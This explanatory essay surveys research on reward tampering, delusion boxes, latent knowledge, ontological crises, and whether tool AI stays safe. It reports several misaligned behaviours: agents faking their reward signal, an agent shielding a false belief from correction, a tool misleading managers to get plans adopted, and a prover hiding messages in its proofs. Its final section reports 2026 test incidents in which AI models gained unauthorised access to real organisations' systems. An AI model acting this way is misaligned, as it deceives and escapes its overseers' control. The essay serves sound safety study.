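An agent that maximises the reward signal is indifferent between the photograph and the button, and prefers both to the fruit. An agent that maximises the reading chooses the photograph, by 1 to 0.9. An agent with the environmental goal chooses the fruit, by 0.9 to 0. All three agents can have the same model and differ only in which column they maximise.

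*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that should collect diamonds but can in effect tape little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The camera still works, because it shows whatever is in front of it, so a test of the camera would find no fault. The picture changes the relation between the camera's reading and the thing the designer cares about. An agent that covers its only camera loses information it may need, which partly discourages this behaviour. It loses much less if it has another camera of its own and covers only the one that determines its reward.

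The agent with the environmental goal relies on its model to tell fruit from photograph. Suppose its model has no concept of a photograph. In this model, the plate either has an apricot on it or doesn't, and the camera shows an apricot exactly when there is one on the plate. While exploring, the agent has often raised a certain card in front of the lens, and an apricot has appeared in the picture each time. Under its model, this can only mean that raising the card puts an apricot on the plate. The agent therefore predicts a success rate of nearly 1 for the card and 0.9 for the fruit, and it raises the card.

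The plate is now empty whichever of the two goals the agent has, but a better model would fix this for the agent with the environmental goal and not for the one that maximises readings. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short note defending goals about the modelled world, grants that such goals need an accurate model. It adds that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself in the head.

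The two goals also differ in whether they give an agent a reason to look for its own mistakes. Suppose the agent's model assigns a 5% chance that the card is only a picture. Under the environmental goal, raising the card then has an expected value of 0.95, which is still better than placing the fruit. If the agent can afterwards look at the plate from the side, and place the fruit if the plate is empty, the expected value rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995, so it has a reason to look. An agent that maximises readings expects a reading of 1 either way, so it gains nothing by looking.

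### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a general version of the photograph called a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its inputs before they reach it. The agent's action has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program d for the box. If the world produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives d(oᵉ). At the start, d changes nothing. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised learners, patterned on AIXI, would use the box.

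One of them maximises reward, which arrives as part of its observations and is never more than 1. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r)

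if not sooner. With an honest average of 0.9, as for the apricot, the threshold is about 0.91. An agent that explores its surroundings can become that confident.

A goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations match a pattern, and that utility halves with each step of delay. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and the box can supply the pattern in two, the agent will use the box when P exceeds 2⁻⁸, or 1 in 256. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, programs the box to produce easily predicted observations. Both agents have to replace what they would otherwise observe, while the reward-seeking agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

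The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. It learns little from the output of a program it wrote itself, so the optimal agent of this kind won't consistently use the box. Ring and Orseau suggest that this kind of agent may be the best design for a general AI. But it would put an apricot on a plate only if doing so taught it something, so it is of little use to a designer who wants a particular result.

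Ring and Orseau call their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and no real computer could run the agents they describe. But the reasoning depends little on those details. In each case, the agent's utility is a function of its observations, which the agent controls.

They also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. The reward-seeking agent could then lose its faked reward, because a rewritten agent might stop using the box. They argue that, in a simplified case, its optimal behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. An agent that has faked its reward may therefore still have reasons to interfere with the world.

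### Utility from a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) replied that people often avoid this kind of delusion. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness from that belief. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing what he believed about the dogs. He proposed computing an agent's utility in a similar way, in two steps, from its history h of actions and observations.

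The agent first infers a model, choosing the program q that best explains the history:

q* = the q that maximises P(h | q) ρ(q)

where ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. It then calculates utility from the hidden states z of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q*) u(h, z)

If the model gives a 90% probability that an apricot is on the plate, and an apricot is worth 1, the utility is 0.9, whatever the camera shows.

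The history has to include actions as well as observations. If an agent has just put a photograph of an apricot in front of the lens and judges the plate from pictures alone, it will conclude that an apricot is there. It can work out what happened if it also takes its own actions into account.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit that is redrawn at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the bit's next value. It normally observes the bit, but it can overwrite the observation with any value. If it doesn't overwrite its observations, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting them, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. If the score had depended on matching the observation instead of the bit, the agent could have overwritten each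 observation to fit its guess and scored 1 every time.

Hibbard's explanation is that such an agent needs information about the world to get a high score. This is clearest in a guessing game, but it also applies to the apricot. An agent that can see the plate can notice that the fruit has rolled off and try again, which raises its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99. Hibbard concedes that the incentive disappears in a deterministic environment once the agent has an accurate model, because it can then predict everything without looking. Losing that incentive doesn't give the agent a reason to cover its lens.

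The proposal requires the designer to write the goal before knowing what the agent's model will contain, because the agent has to learn the model. Hibbard's solution is a specification, such as a description and some pictures of a person, that the agent matches to a structure in its model. The specification may match nothing, or several things at once. He accepts that this method can't be used in environments the designer knows nothing about, and that two examples do not prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves. But he expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work.

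*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative that needs no learned model. If a fixed policy reliably does the job, a reward function that takes the whole history as input can reward the agent only as long as it has followed that policy exactly. This avoids the problem with the photograph, but a designer who could write down the policy would not need an agent to search for one.

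### Attaching the goal by training

Designers often train a goal into an agent through feedback instead of writing a specification, and this can leave unclear which goal the agent has learned. Arbital gives a toy example. In the first phase, the agent can take only a narrow range of actions, and within that range the reward arrives exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. Later the range widens, and some of the new actions produce the reward more easily without an apricot. "Get the reward" and "get an apricot on the plate" fit the first phase equally well.

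One approach is to find a method that identifies the cause of the reward, the apricot, while the agent cannot yet interfere, and then makes that cause the goal. Another is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers widen the agent's range several times while an extra signal marks which rewards were fake, then switch the signal off and see whether the agent has learned not to tamper in general. In a signed remark, Eliezer Yudkowsky judges the second approach much easier to try but shallower. If a stranger started interfering with the button, an agent that had only learned not to tamper might follow the false reward, while one that had identified the apricot as its goal should keep placing fruit.

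In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honesty. A variable is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly. Their example is a system that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining. The developers see only the same reports, so their feedback cannot depend directly on the sunshine, and they can reward only answers they judge to be true.

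Training could produce an honest system, which reports what it believes, or one that gives the answer its evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training, both systems earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce the honest one. Suppose developers train a system to say whether there is an apricot on a plate, using pictures with no tricks in them. If someone later empties the plate and holds a photograph of an apricot on it in front of the lens, the honest system answers no if it has inferred what happened, and the other answers yes.

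The theorem is about certainty, so it gives no probability that training will produce the dishonest system. It also does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings. Although the theorem concerns answers, the same difficulty applies to goals. If the apricot and the reward always occur together in training, the agent's behaviour there cannot show which of them it is pursuing.

### When the model outgrows the goal

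Even a goal that refers to the right thing may stop making sense when the agent improves its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, how it should score a state is no longer obvious. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains.

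A goal about sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the agent has the same sensors before and after. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the world and an agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for them. He proposes translating the goal instead. A map φ gives, for each state s of the new model, the probabilities of the old states s₀ that correspond to it, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

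U_new(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) U_old(s₀)

To find φ, a program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a state of the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The predicted sensor readings should also agree. The program minimises the total mismatch, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence.

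De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers that there are five. The best map found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the goal would translate less neatly, because the same map would give 1 to the second cell and about 0.5 to the middle one.

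De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model. It also relies on sensor readings, which helps in the corridor because the agent can see whether it is at either end. In the plate example, relying on them can preserve a mistake. Suppose the agent that lacked the concept of a photograph acquires it. Its new model has three states: an apricot on the plate, an empty plate with a clear view, and an empty plate behind a photograph. In the old model, the camera showed an apricot only if one was on the plate. If the camera is the agent's only sensor, matching the readings forces φ to translate "empty plate behind a photograph" as "apricot on the plate". The agent would then know that the plate was empty but still score the photograph as highly as a real apricot.

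### The pointers problem

A person would say this translation is wrong because "apricot on the plate" always meant the fruit, even when the agent could not tell the difference. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* asks what could make that true. It starts from the observation that people mostly care about things they infer, such as other people's happiness, rather than about what reaches their eyes and ears. In modeling terms, what they want is a function of latent variables. They care about the actual values of those variables rather than their own estimates. For example, someone can want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be happy without ever finding out whether the friend is.

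An AI that confuses the two can do great harm. The essay imagines an AI that learns what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank them. The person gives low ranks to worlds with visible mass graves but overlooks killings that the pictures don't show. Having learned to satisfy the person's estimate, the AI may conclude that the person prefers atrocities that stay out of the news.

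The variables in a model may refer to nothing, which complicates the obvious correction of aiming at what they refer to. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. The pointers problem is to say which things in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a given model, and what "correspond" means. This problem makes it hard for an AI to help someone, because planning with the person's own model makes its predictions as poor as theirs, while a better model may not contain the variables they care about.

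The problem is mild for some concepts, such as the essay's example of "tree". Any agent that looks closely at one tree can predict a good deal about others, so even an agent with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. It is also not always a serious problem when a concept refers to nothing real. A person who lights incense for ghosts but cares mostly about their living family can learn that there are no ghosts and change very little. Someone who tries to be honest because they believe their ancestors are watching has a harder question to settle, and an AI could not settle it just by looking up the facts about ghosts.

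*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a partial answer for two agents who make the same predictions about a pair of observations but explain them with different latent variables. It states two conditions under which one agent's variable is guaranteed to carry over to the other's model. The variable must account for the whole connection between the two observations, and either observation alone must give as much information about it as both do together. Suppose two cameras watch the plate from opposite sides. The kind of fruit roughly meets both conditions, because it explains why the pictures agree and anyone can recognise an apricot from either one. The happiness of ghosts does not, since no observation reveals it. The agents may disagree about other observations, but having to make the same predictions about this pair is still a limitation, because people would want an AI's help most where its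 predictions are better than theirs.

### Does optimisation happen inside the mind?

The forum post *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* concludes that a planner has a strong effect on the world only where its model matches the world, because the planner searches the model. The post adds that an agent may notice a mismatch, "not care", and keep planning with the model. Even its decision whether to correct the model depends on goals that it evaluates with its current model.

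Every planner acts according to a model in this sense. It does not follow that every planner values states of its model. Suppose the apricot agent can write "there is an apricot on the plate" into its own memory, in a way that it will later believe. Let M be its present model and a an action, and compare two rules:

valuing the world: choose the a that maximises E_M[ U(the plate after a) ]

valuing the model: choose the a that maximises E_M[ U(what the agent will believe about the plate after a) ]

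Both rules use M to predict the results. An agent that values the world predicts that writing to its memory will leave the plate empty, so writing scores 0 and placing the fruit scores 0.9. An agent that values its model gives writing a score of 1. The robot on the patch of oil follows the second rule because its designer chose to reward a position estimate, which planning does not require.

If an agent knows its model is wrong, that knowledge is presumably stored somewhere in the agent. It might still plan with the model on purpose because the model is simpler, as when a robot knows about a 2% slip but ignores it over short distances. Or its planner may have no access to what another part of the agent has recorded, which is a design fault.

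In another case the post describes, designers give an agent the false belief that forbidden acts, such as deceiving people, lead straight to a final state with a large penalty, and they prevent training from correcting this belief. The agent has enough information to discover the error and could repair its model. But it predicts that its repaired self would commit forbidden acts, which lead to the penalty according to its present model, so it leaves the error in place.

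This is coherent, and Hibbard proves something similar about goals. An agent that considers rewriting its utility function judges the change by its current one. Under certain assumptions, including that nothing else can alter its program, it will never choose to make the change. In the post's example, though, the agent kept its false belief long enough to start protecting it only because the designers had blocked the usual correction. The example shows only that such an agent is possible, and the post does not claim that planners tend to become like this.

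*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes how the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose a reward function takes an agent's beliefs as a list of numbers, and the agent's model represents a 90% belief in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent updates to its model, even ones that would make it more accurate. Its designers can remove this incentive by updating the reward function to match each new model, which is de Blanc's translation problem again. They can also build the agent to plan as if its model will stay the same.

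A commenter on the post objects that people and companies have very limited models and still optimise, mostly by trial and error. Companies reduce their tax bills, for example, by predicting, trying things and learning from the results. This is a good reply to the suggestion that only an agent with an excellent model can strongly affect the world. However, trial and error improves an agent only by the measure it uses to judge success. A company can see how much tax it paid, but the apricot agent with no concept of a photograph will judge every trial a success if it checks the results only through the covered camera, and more trials will make it more confident. It needs a check that the photograph does not affect, such as a scale under the plate.

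Another comment argues that nobody can keep improving an agent's model while relying on the agent to stay trapped in it, because the model will eventually match the world too well. Competence does require an agent to correct errors that spoil its plans, so a capable agent is unlikely to ignore reality in general, but a single protected error is more plausible. An agent that wrongly believes that deception ends in disaster can still repair engines and book flights, since those tasks never test the belief. Greater competence also doesn't change which column of the table an agent maximises.

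Another comment suggests that some advanced agents might see no relevant difference between the world and a detailed model of it, and be content to arrange things in the model, as people enjoy laying out a town in the game SimCity. Such an agent would value states of the model itself, much like an agent whose whole task is formal. A reply points out that it might still act in the real world to get more computing power.

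## Restricting an agent to a model of its problem

A chess program doesn't share the apricot agent's trouble with what its goal refers to. The rules of chess define checkmate, so a checkmate in the program's model of the game is a real checkmate. This suggests that a powerful problem-solver could be made safe by giving it only tasks in which the task model is the whole environment.

Such a task has four parts: a set of states, the options in each state, a rule that gives the next state, and a score. In chess, these are the positions, the legal moves, the effect of each move on the board, and the result of the game. For a theorem prover, a state is a list of statements that starts with the axioms. Each option adds a statement to the list by applying a rule of inference, and the prover succeeds when the target statement appears. For a route planner, the states are junctions, the options are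 the roads that leave them, and the score is the total travel time, where lower is better. A task is closed if all four parts are mathematical objects and nothing else affects the score.

The route planner differs from the other two because its network of roads also represents a town. If a bridge closed last week, the route across it may still be the shortest in the network, but it is useless to a driver. A chess program cannot make this kind of mistake because its model does not represent a separate game that could differ from it.

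### The case for closed tasks

The argument that an agent with a closed task is safe runs as follows:

1. Every option is a move inside the formal object.
2. The rules alone determine what follows each move.
3. The score depends only on the states that follow.
4. A plan's score is therefore the same whatever happens outside, and a search for the highest score has no reason to prefer a plan for its outside effects.

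A program that plays chess by searching the game tree considers only legal moves, so it cannot choose to distract its opponent as a person who is losing might. If one of its legal moves happened to startle a human opponent, the search would not rate that move any higher for it.

In the abstract task, a chess program's only options are moves, but the computer running it also draws power, warms the room and sends signals to a screen. These effects matter if a fault in the program lets a move do something that the rules don't describe. Suppose a proof checker wrongly accepts one kind of badly formed line as a proof of anything. A thorough search for whatever the checker accepts will tend to find that line, just as a planner finds a route through a wall missing from its map. That fault produces only a false theorem. A fault that let a line of "proof" overwrite other parts of the computer's memory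 would be more serious, because the prover could then act outside the formal task. Designers can reduce this risk by making the checker small enough for people to inspect.

The rules of chess determine which replies are legal, but not which one a human opponent will choose. Many chess programs assume that the opponent will play the best move. A program trained to predict how people reply contains a model of people, and it may learn that certain moves make them resign early. It still chooses only among chess moves, but its predictions of what follows them now depend on how people behave, which is something outside the game.

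A detail such as the choice of clock can determine whether an agent's score depends only on what happens inside its model. In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, a commenter proposes a "Math Oracle" that receives axioms and a target statement and must prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible. It can write and run programs, but only in a virtual computer, and its operators restore it to its initial state after each problem. Its score is 1/T, where T is the time it takes. If T were measured in seconds, the oracle would gain from getting better hardware. A proof that takes 6 billion computing cycles would score 0.5 on a machine that runs 3 billion cycles a second, because it would take two seconds, and 1 on a machine twice as fast. The commenter instead measures T in cycles of the virtual computer, so the hardware doesn't affect the score.

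The commenter argues that the oracle is safe because it knows too little to be dangerous. Its axioms, its target and its own code are compatible with countless worlds, and the restarts keep it from learning more between problems. Someone replies that this ignorance also limits its usefulness. With only general axioms it can do abstract mathematics, with some physics it could help engineers, and with detailed knowledge of the earth and its people it might become very dangerous.

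That reply is a good answer to an argument that relies on the agent's ignorance of the world, but the four-step argument does not require such ignorance. A chess program with an encyclopaedia in its memory still has no move that would use the encyclopaedia. Knowledge of the world becomes dangerous when the agent also has options that affect the world or a score that depends on the world.

### Fixing a sink and proving a theorem

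The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor contrasts fixing a sink with proving a theorem. A repair succeeds if the sink works afterwards, so when problems like this are hard enough, a system that pursues that effect in the world will do better than one that doesn't. Proofs are judged by the rules of a formal system, so success involves no effect in the world.

A prover may still have to reason about consequences. Taylor points out that mathematicians predict where a line of thought will lead, and that a system proving hard theorems will need to do the same. Simpler formal tasks, such as multiplying large numbers, don't require this. Suppose a prover can try an approach that takes one hour and works 20% of the time, or one that takes four hours and works 50% of the time. If it tries the short approach first and the long one only if that fails, the expected time is 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 hours. In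 the opposite order, the expected time is 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 hours, so it should start with the short one. Choosing the order this way is planning, but the prover is planning only its own computations.

Human mathematicians also consider material consequences, such as whether talking to a colleague would help. Suppose the prover could send a message asking for a computer twice as fast, and that getting one took half an hour. The expected time would fall to 0.5 + 2.1 = 2.6 hours, so a prover that minimises hours would send the message. Its goal would still be to prove the theorem, so a formal goal is not enough to stop a planner from acting on the world. The designer also has to leave out options like sending the message, or measure time in a way that a faster computer does not change.

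### What training may select

The four-step argument describes a search over formal options. If designers write this search by hand, they know that the program carries it out, apart from bugs, but if they instead train a neural network on formal problems, they know only that the network scored well on them.

Taylor describes how such training could go wrong. A system trained on varied problems benefits from methods that work on many kinds of problem, such as balancing the exploration of new ideas against the use of familiar ones, so training may produce a general problem-solver that the system applies to each case. A capable system could also use the problems to infer something about the people who set them. If the general problem-solver plans with its model of those people and their world as readily as with the formal problem, it may start to pursue results in the world. Taylor suggests,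 for example, that an AI mathematician might acquire an abstract aim, such as gaining more options or satisfying a taste it developed through mathematics, and apply it to the world as well.

Even in pure mathematics, a system has some reason to model the source of its problems. Suppose 75% of the statements in a set of exercises are true, and that a search for a proof takes an hour, as does a search for a disproof. A prover that always looks for a proof first needs 1.25 hours on average, against 1.75 if it looks for a disproof first. The 75% comes from how people write exercises rather than from mathematics itself. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who asked for it, but the source matters more in other tasks. The right caption for a photograph, for example, depends on how people describe photographs.

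But modelling the source of a problem is different from caring what happens there, and Taylor calls this part of her argument speculative. She compares the system to animals bred to solve problems, which would surely want other things as well, but says the analogy is imperfect because machine learning selects much more directly for performance on the task. A system that also pursued something else would probably solve the problems slightly less well than one that didn't, but training might still produce it if it is simpler. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not settle the matter, since it shows that a competent agent's policy contains a model of the environment in which it is competent, which for a chess player is chess.

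People could not detect such a system from good results on formal problems, because solving the problems they set is useful for many aims, including ones it could pursue only later. Taylor is less worried about systems trained mainly to do well at the next step, such as language models learning to predict text. Training penalizes a network that gives up accuracy now to make later predictions easier.

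A designer can limit the damage by restricting the output. If a checker would accept any of 1,024 proofs of a theorem, the prover can encode ten bits of information in its choice of proof, which over 100 theorems is enough for a message of about 125 characters. If the checker instead discards each proof and reports only that it was valid, the prover can still withhold a proof of a true statement, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false one. This is a considerable loss for mathematicians, who would learn which theorems are true but not why.

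### When people use the answers

Solving a closed task can have large effects on the world even if the solver has no plans for the world. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern points out that a route planner's routes are meant to be followed, and following them changes the traffic. Suppose crossing a bridge takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, and a ring road always takes 18 minutes. If 1,000 drivers ask for directions while the bridge is empty, and the planner treats traffic as fixed, it sends all of them across the bridge, which takes them 20 minutes each. The planner had no way to represent the jam, so causing it did not improve any route's score.

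The four-step argument doesn't cover this kind of harm, because it excludes only plans that aim at outside effects. Trying to fix the problem can also open the task. Suppose the company retrains the planner on how accurately it predicts arrival times. The planner's score then depends on the actual roads, which its recommendations affect. It can improve that score by sending everyone along the ring road, which always takes 18 minutes, even when the bridge would be faster.

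Many useful tasks also have no complete formal statement. A hospital can fully state its rota rules, such as how many nurses each shift needs and how long they must rest between shifts, but not everything that makes a rota good for patients and bearable for nurses. The solver can be restricted to a model of those rules while people decide whether its answer is acceptable. This works because people can read a rota, but it becomes less reliable as answers get longer and their effects harder to foresee.

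### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to extend this arrangement to general AI. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, he distinguished tools from agents. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including the action's likely effects and other actions that would also score well.

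His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program does not try to maximise anything by displaying a route, so he saw no reason to expect it to deliberately manipulate the user, though it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. He also argued that programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, and that a general AI in tool mode could be extremely useful.

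Karnofsky's proposal covers more than closed tasks. A program that displays the best chess move has a closed task, but a program that advises a government on preventing a famine has to predict how farmers, markets and voters will behave, so its calculation is about the world even if its output is only text.

In the discussion that followed, critics objected that giving an answer is also an action. Suppose someone asks whether a bank will fail this month. A published prediction that it will survive turns out to be right 60% of the time. A published prediction that it will fail is right 99% of the time, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A system that chooses the answer most likely to be true once people have read it will predict failure, and so cause it.

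Defenders replied that this happens only if the system is designed to count the effects of its own answer, which an ordinary tool would not do. But a general predictor might learn about its own influence the same way it learns about anything else. One suggested remedy is to ask it what would happen if a random event caused its answer to be discarded unread. None of this affects a theorem prover, because whether a theorem is true does not depend on anyone reading the proof.

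### Plans and their summaries

Armstrong considers a superintelligent tool that someone asks to prevent human suffering. One plan is to kill everyone, and another is to cure all diseases. To choose the second, people would have to rely on the tool's summaries, because the actual plan would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician. Armstrong concludes that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem.

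If the tool counts a summary as good when people later agree that it was, then a plan that changes people until they agree will score well. An objective definition of a good summary may leave out something important, such as people's freedom to make their own decisions. Designers can't settle the matter by comparing several summaries, because they don't know what the plan contains. Spot checks help only a little, because if one step in 10,000 is disastrous, someone who inspects 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

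A commenter objected that Armstrong assumes a tool whose reasoning nobody can follow, while Karnofsky seems to have had a transparent one in mind. Another answered that transparent methods are usually less accurate, even in spam filtering. People can inspect a proof without understanding how the prover found it, because a program can check every line, but no such program exists for checking a plan to prevent suffering.

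Armstrong also argues that a tool would propose only plans that people cannot or will not stop. A plan that began with a series of murders would score badly, because people would abandon it after the first few and it would not achieve its goal. A plan that people find irresistible until it is too late would score well. So would a plan that uses the most powerful resource available, the AI itself, for instance by getting people to release it or consult it constantly.

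Whether this follows depends on how the tool scores a plan, as a commenter on Armstrong's post also noticed. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, separates advice meant to produce results from advice meant to produce results if someone accepts it. In symbols, these are two different rules:

choose the message m that maximises E[ P | people receive m ]

choose the plan a that maximises E[ P | people carry out a ]

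Suppose a tool recommends plans to shorten hospital queues. One plan is worth 10 if the hospital carries it out, but an honest description has a 30% chance of persuading the managers. Another is worth 6, and an honest description has a 90% chance. If the tool scores each message by multiplying the plan's value by the chance of persuading the managers, the honest descriptions get 3 and 5.4. A misleading description of the first plan with a 95% chance of persuading them gets 9.5, so the tool chooses it. If the tool instead scores plans on the assumption that the hospital carries them out, the first plan gets 10 and the second 6, however the tool describes them.

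The second rule also answers much of Armstrong's argument about plans that nobody can stop. If "carry out" means following the plan to the end, a plan that starts with murders can still score highly and appear on the list, where people can see it and reject it. If it only means starting the plan, his argument still applies, because plans that people later abandon score badly. The rule removes a reason to mislead the managers, but it gives no reason to tell them that the plan closes a rural clinic, so the summary may still be incomplete. Drexler also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

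### Answers that are agents

Even a system that doesn't aim to persuade anyone could give a dangerous answer. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical language model that only predicts text and has no goals or lasting memory. Someone asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that calls the model again for a list of ideas, then calls it to turn each idea into code, and runs the code. The program and the model together form an agent, although neither is one on its own. The model wrote the program because a program that pursues a goal is often a good answer to a question about how to reach that goal.

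In the story, the person reads the program but doesn't run it. The essay then describes how running it could produce a network of self-improving programs and end in catastrophe. The story isn't evidence of how likely each step is, but the essay is right about the more modest point that a system's advice can create an agent even if the system isn't one. The objection applies wherever "build this agent" is a possible answer, which it isn't when the request is for a chess move or a proof. The Math Oracle could write goal-directed programs of its own, but they would be confined to the same virtual computer as long as that computer works as intended.

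### Why tools turn into agents

Gwern's economic argument concerns what happens to tools after people start using them. If a person must approve every decision, the person limits the speed of the whole process. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If a fraction f of the time goes to steps that become k times as fast, the total speeds up by a factor of

1 / ( (1 − f) + f / k )

If a trader's approval takes half the time of each trade, f is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. A firm that removes the trader escapes this limit, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. From around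 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes, and people now mostly prepare openings.

Gwern's second argument, which he considers more important, is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose what data to collect, which parts of an input to examine and how long to compute. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by taking no other actions, so once it has enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as the tool.

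These arguments are much stronger for advice about the world than for closed tasks. Chess programs replaced their human partners but could still only play chess. A prover that chooses which lemma to try next is also an agent by Gwern's broad standard, but its choices remain inside the formal problem. The danger comes with the external resources he lists, such as the internet, because a prover that can search online or order more computing time no longer has a closed task. With advice about the world, removing the person turns every recommendation into an action. Gwern notes that people would rather be driven to their destination than get good directions and drive themselves.

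### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler expects general capability to come from many systems that each provide a service, such as translating text, designing parts or developing further services, and he disputes that competitive AI has to be a general agent. Developers normally limit a service's purpose, actions, resources and side effects. A car's software drives that car, usually on particular streets, and a system for studying cancer would run experiments in particular laboratories.

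Drexler's services are not closed formal tasks. Nobody has a formal definition of a correct translation, for example, and Drexler points out that developers of translation systems don't need one. The training data, the measure of success and the resource limits define the task implicitly. He also thinks a translator can safely know a great deal about the world, which helps it resolve ambiguous sentences. This agrees with the case of the chess program and the encyclopaedia, but the support is weaker here because the rules of chess exclude outside actions by definition, while a trained translator stays on task only if training has made it do so.

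Drexler and Taylor therefore disagree mainly about what strong training favours. Drexler argues that optimising a system for a bounded task narrows its focus, because anything unrelated wastes resources. Taylor accepts that this pressure exists but thinks a general problem-solver may be easier to find through training. Who is right probably depends on the task. A translation system that uses capacity for its own plans will translate worse. But a system that manages a year-long research project has to plan over long periods anyway, and more of what it learns would also be useful for other aims.

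Drexler answers part of the argument about speed by distinguishing three roles for people. Participants work inside a development process and may slow it down. Guides set its objectives and monitors watch for problems, but neither has to approve every step. He applies this distinction to basic AI research and says that applications with direct effects on the world raise different concerns. The distinction would not help the trader, whose approval is one of the steps.

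Drexler suggests judging plans with models that predict what people would approve of, trained on sources such as news, history, fiction and law. A system could use them to predict that people would object to closing clinics. He notes that predicting approval of an event is different from predicting the event, so these models can assess only a plan's foreseen effects. He also concedes that the usual problems of specifying human values remain for tasks with broad effects on society, and that researchers need to study when a collection of services might start to behave like an agent. His defence is therefore most convincing for services with narrow effects that people can check.

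### Taking the world for the task

A closed design relies on the agent being unable to act outside its task. An agent that can act on the world may mistakenly treat the world as part of its task. For example, a trainee pilot who believes a real aircraft is a simulator may fly it into a hillside to see what happens.

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, reported incidents of roughly this kind in security tests. The testers had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), said the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity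 incidents* (2026), withdrew that explanation as too confident because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. One model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Another took the internet for a complete replica, then realised it was real and stopped. A third recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning about the evidence and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

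The third model's mistake was about permission, since it had correctly identified its target as real. An agent that is sincerely unsure whether its surroundings are real also needs to consider what happens if it is wrong. Suppose an action gains g in an exercise and does harm h in the world, and the agent gives a probability p to the world being real. The action is worthwhile only if

p < g / (g + h)

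If the harm is 99 times the gain, the agent should act only when the chance that the situation is real is below 1%. An agent that is 95% sure it is in an exercise still has a 5% chance of being wrong, so it should not act, and should look for a way to find out or ask someone.

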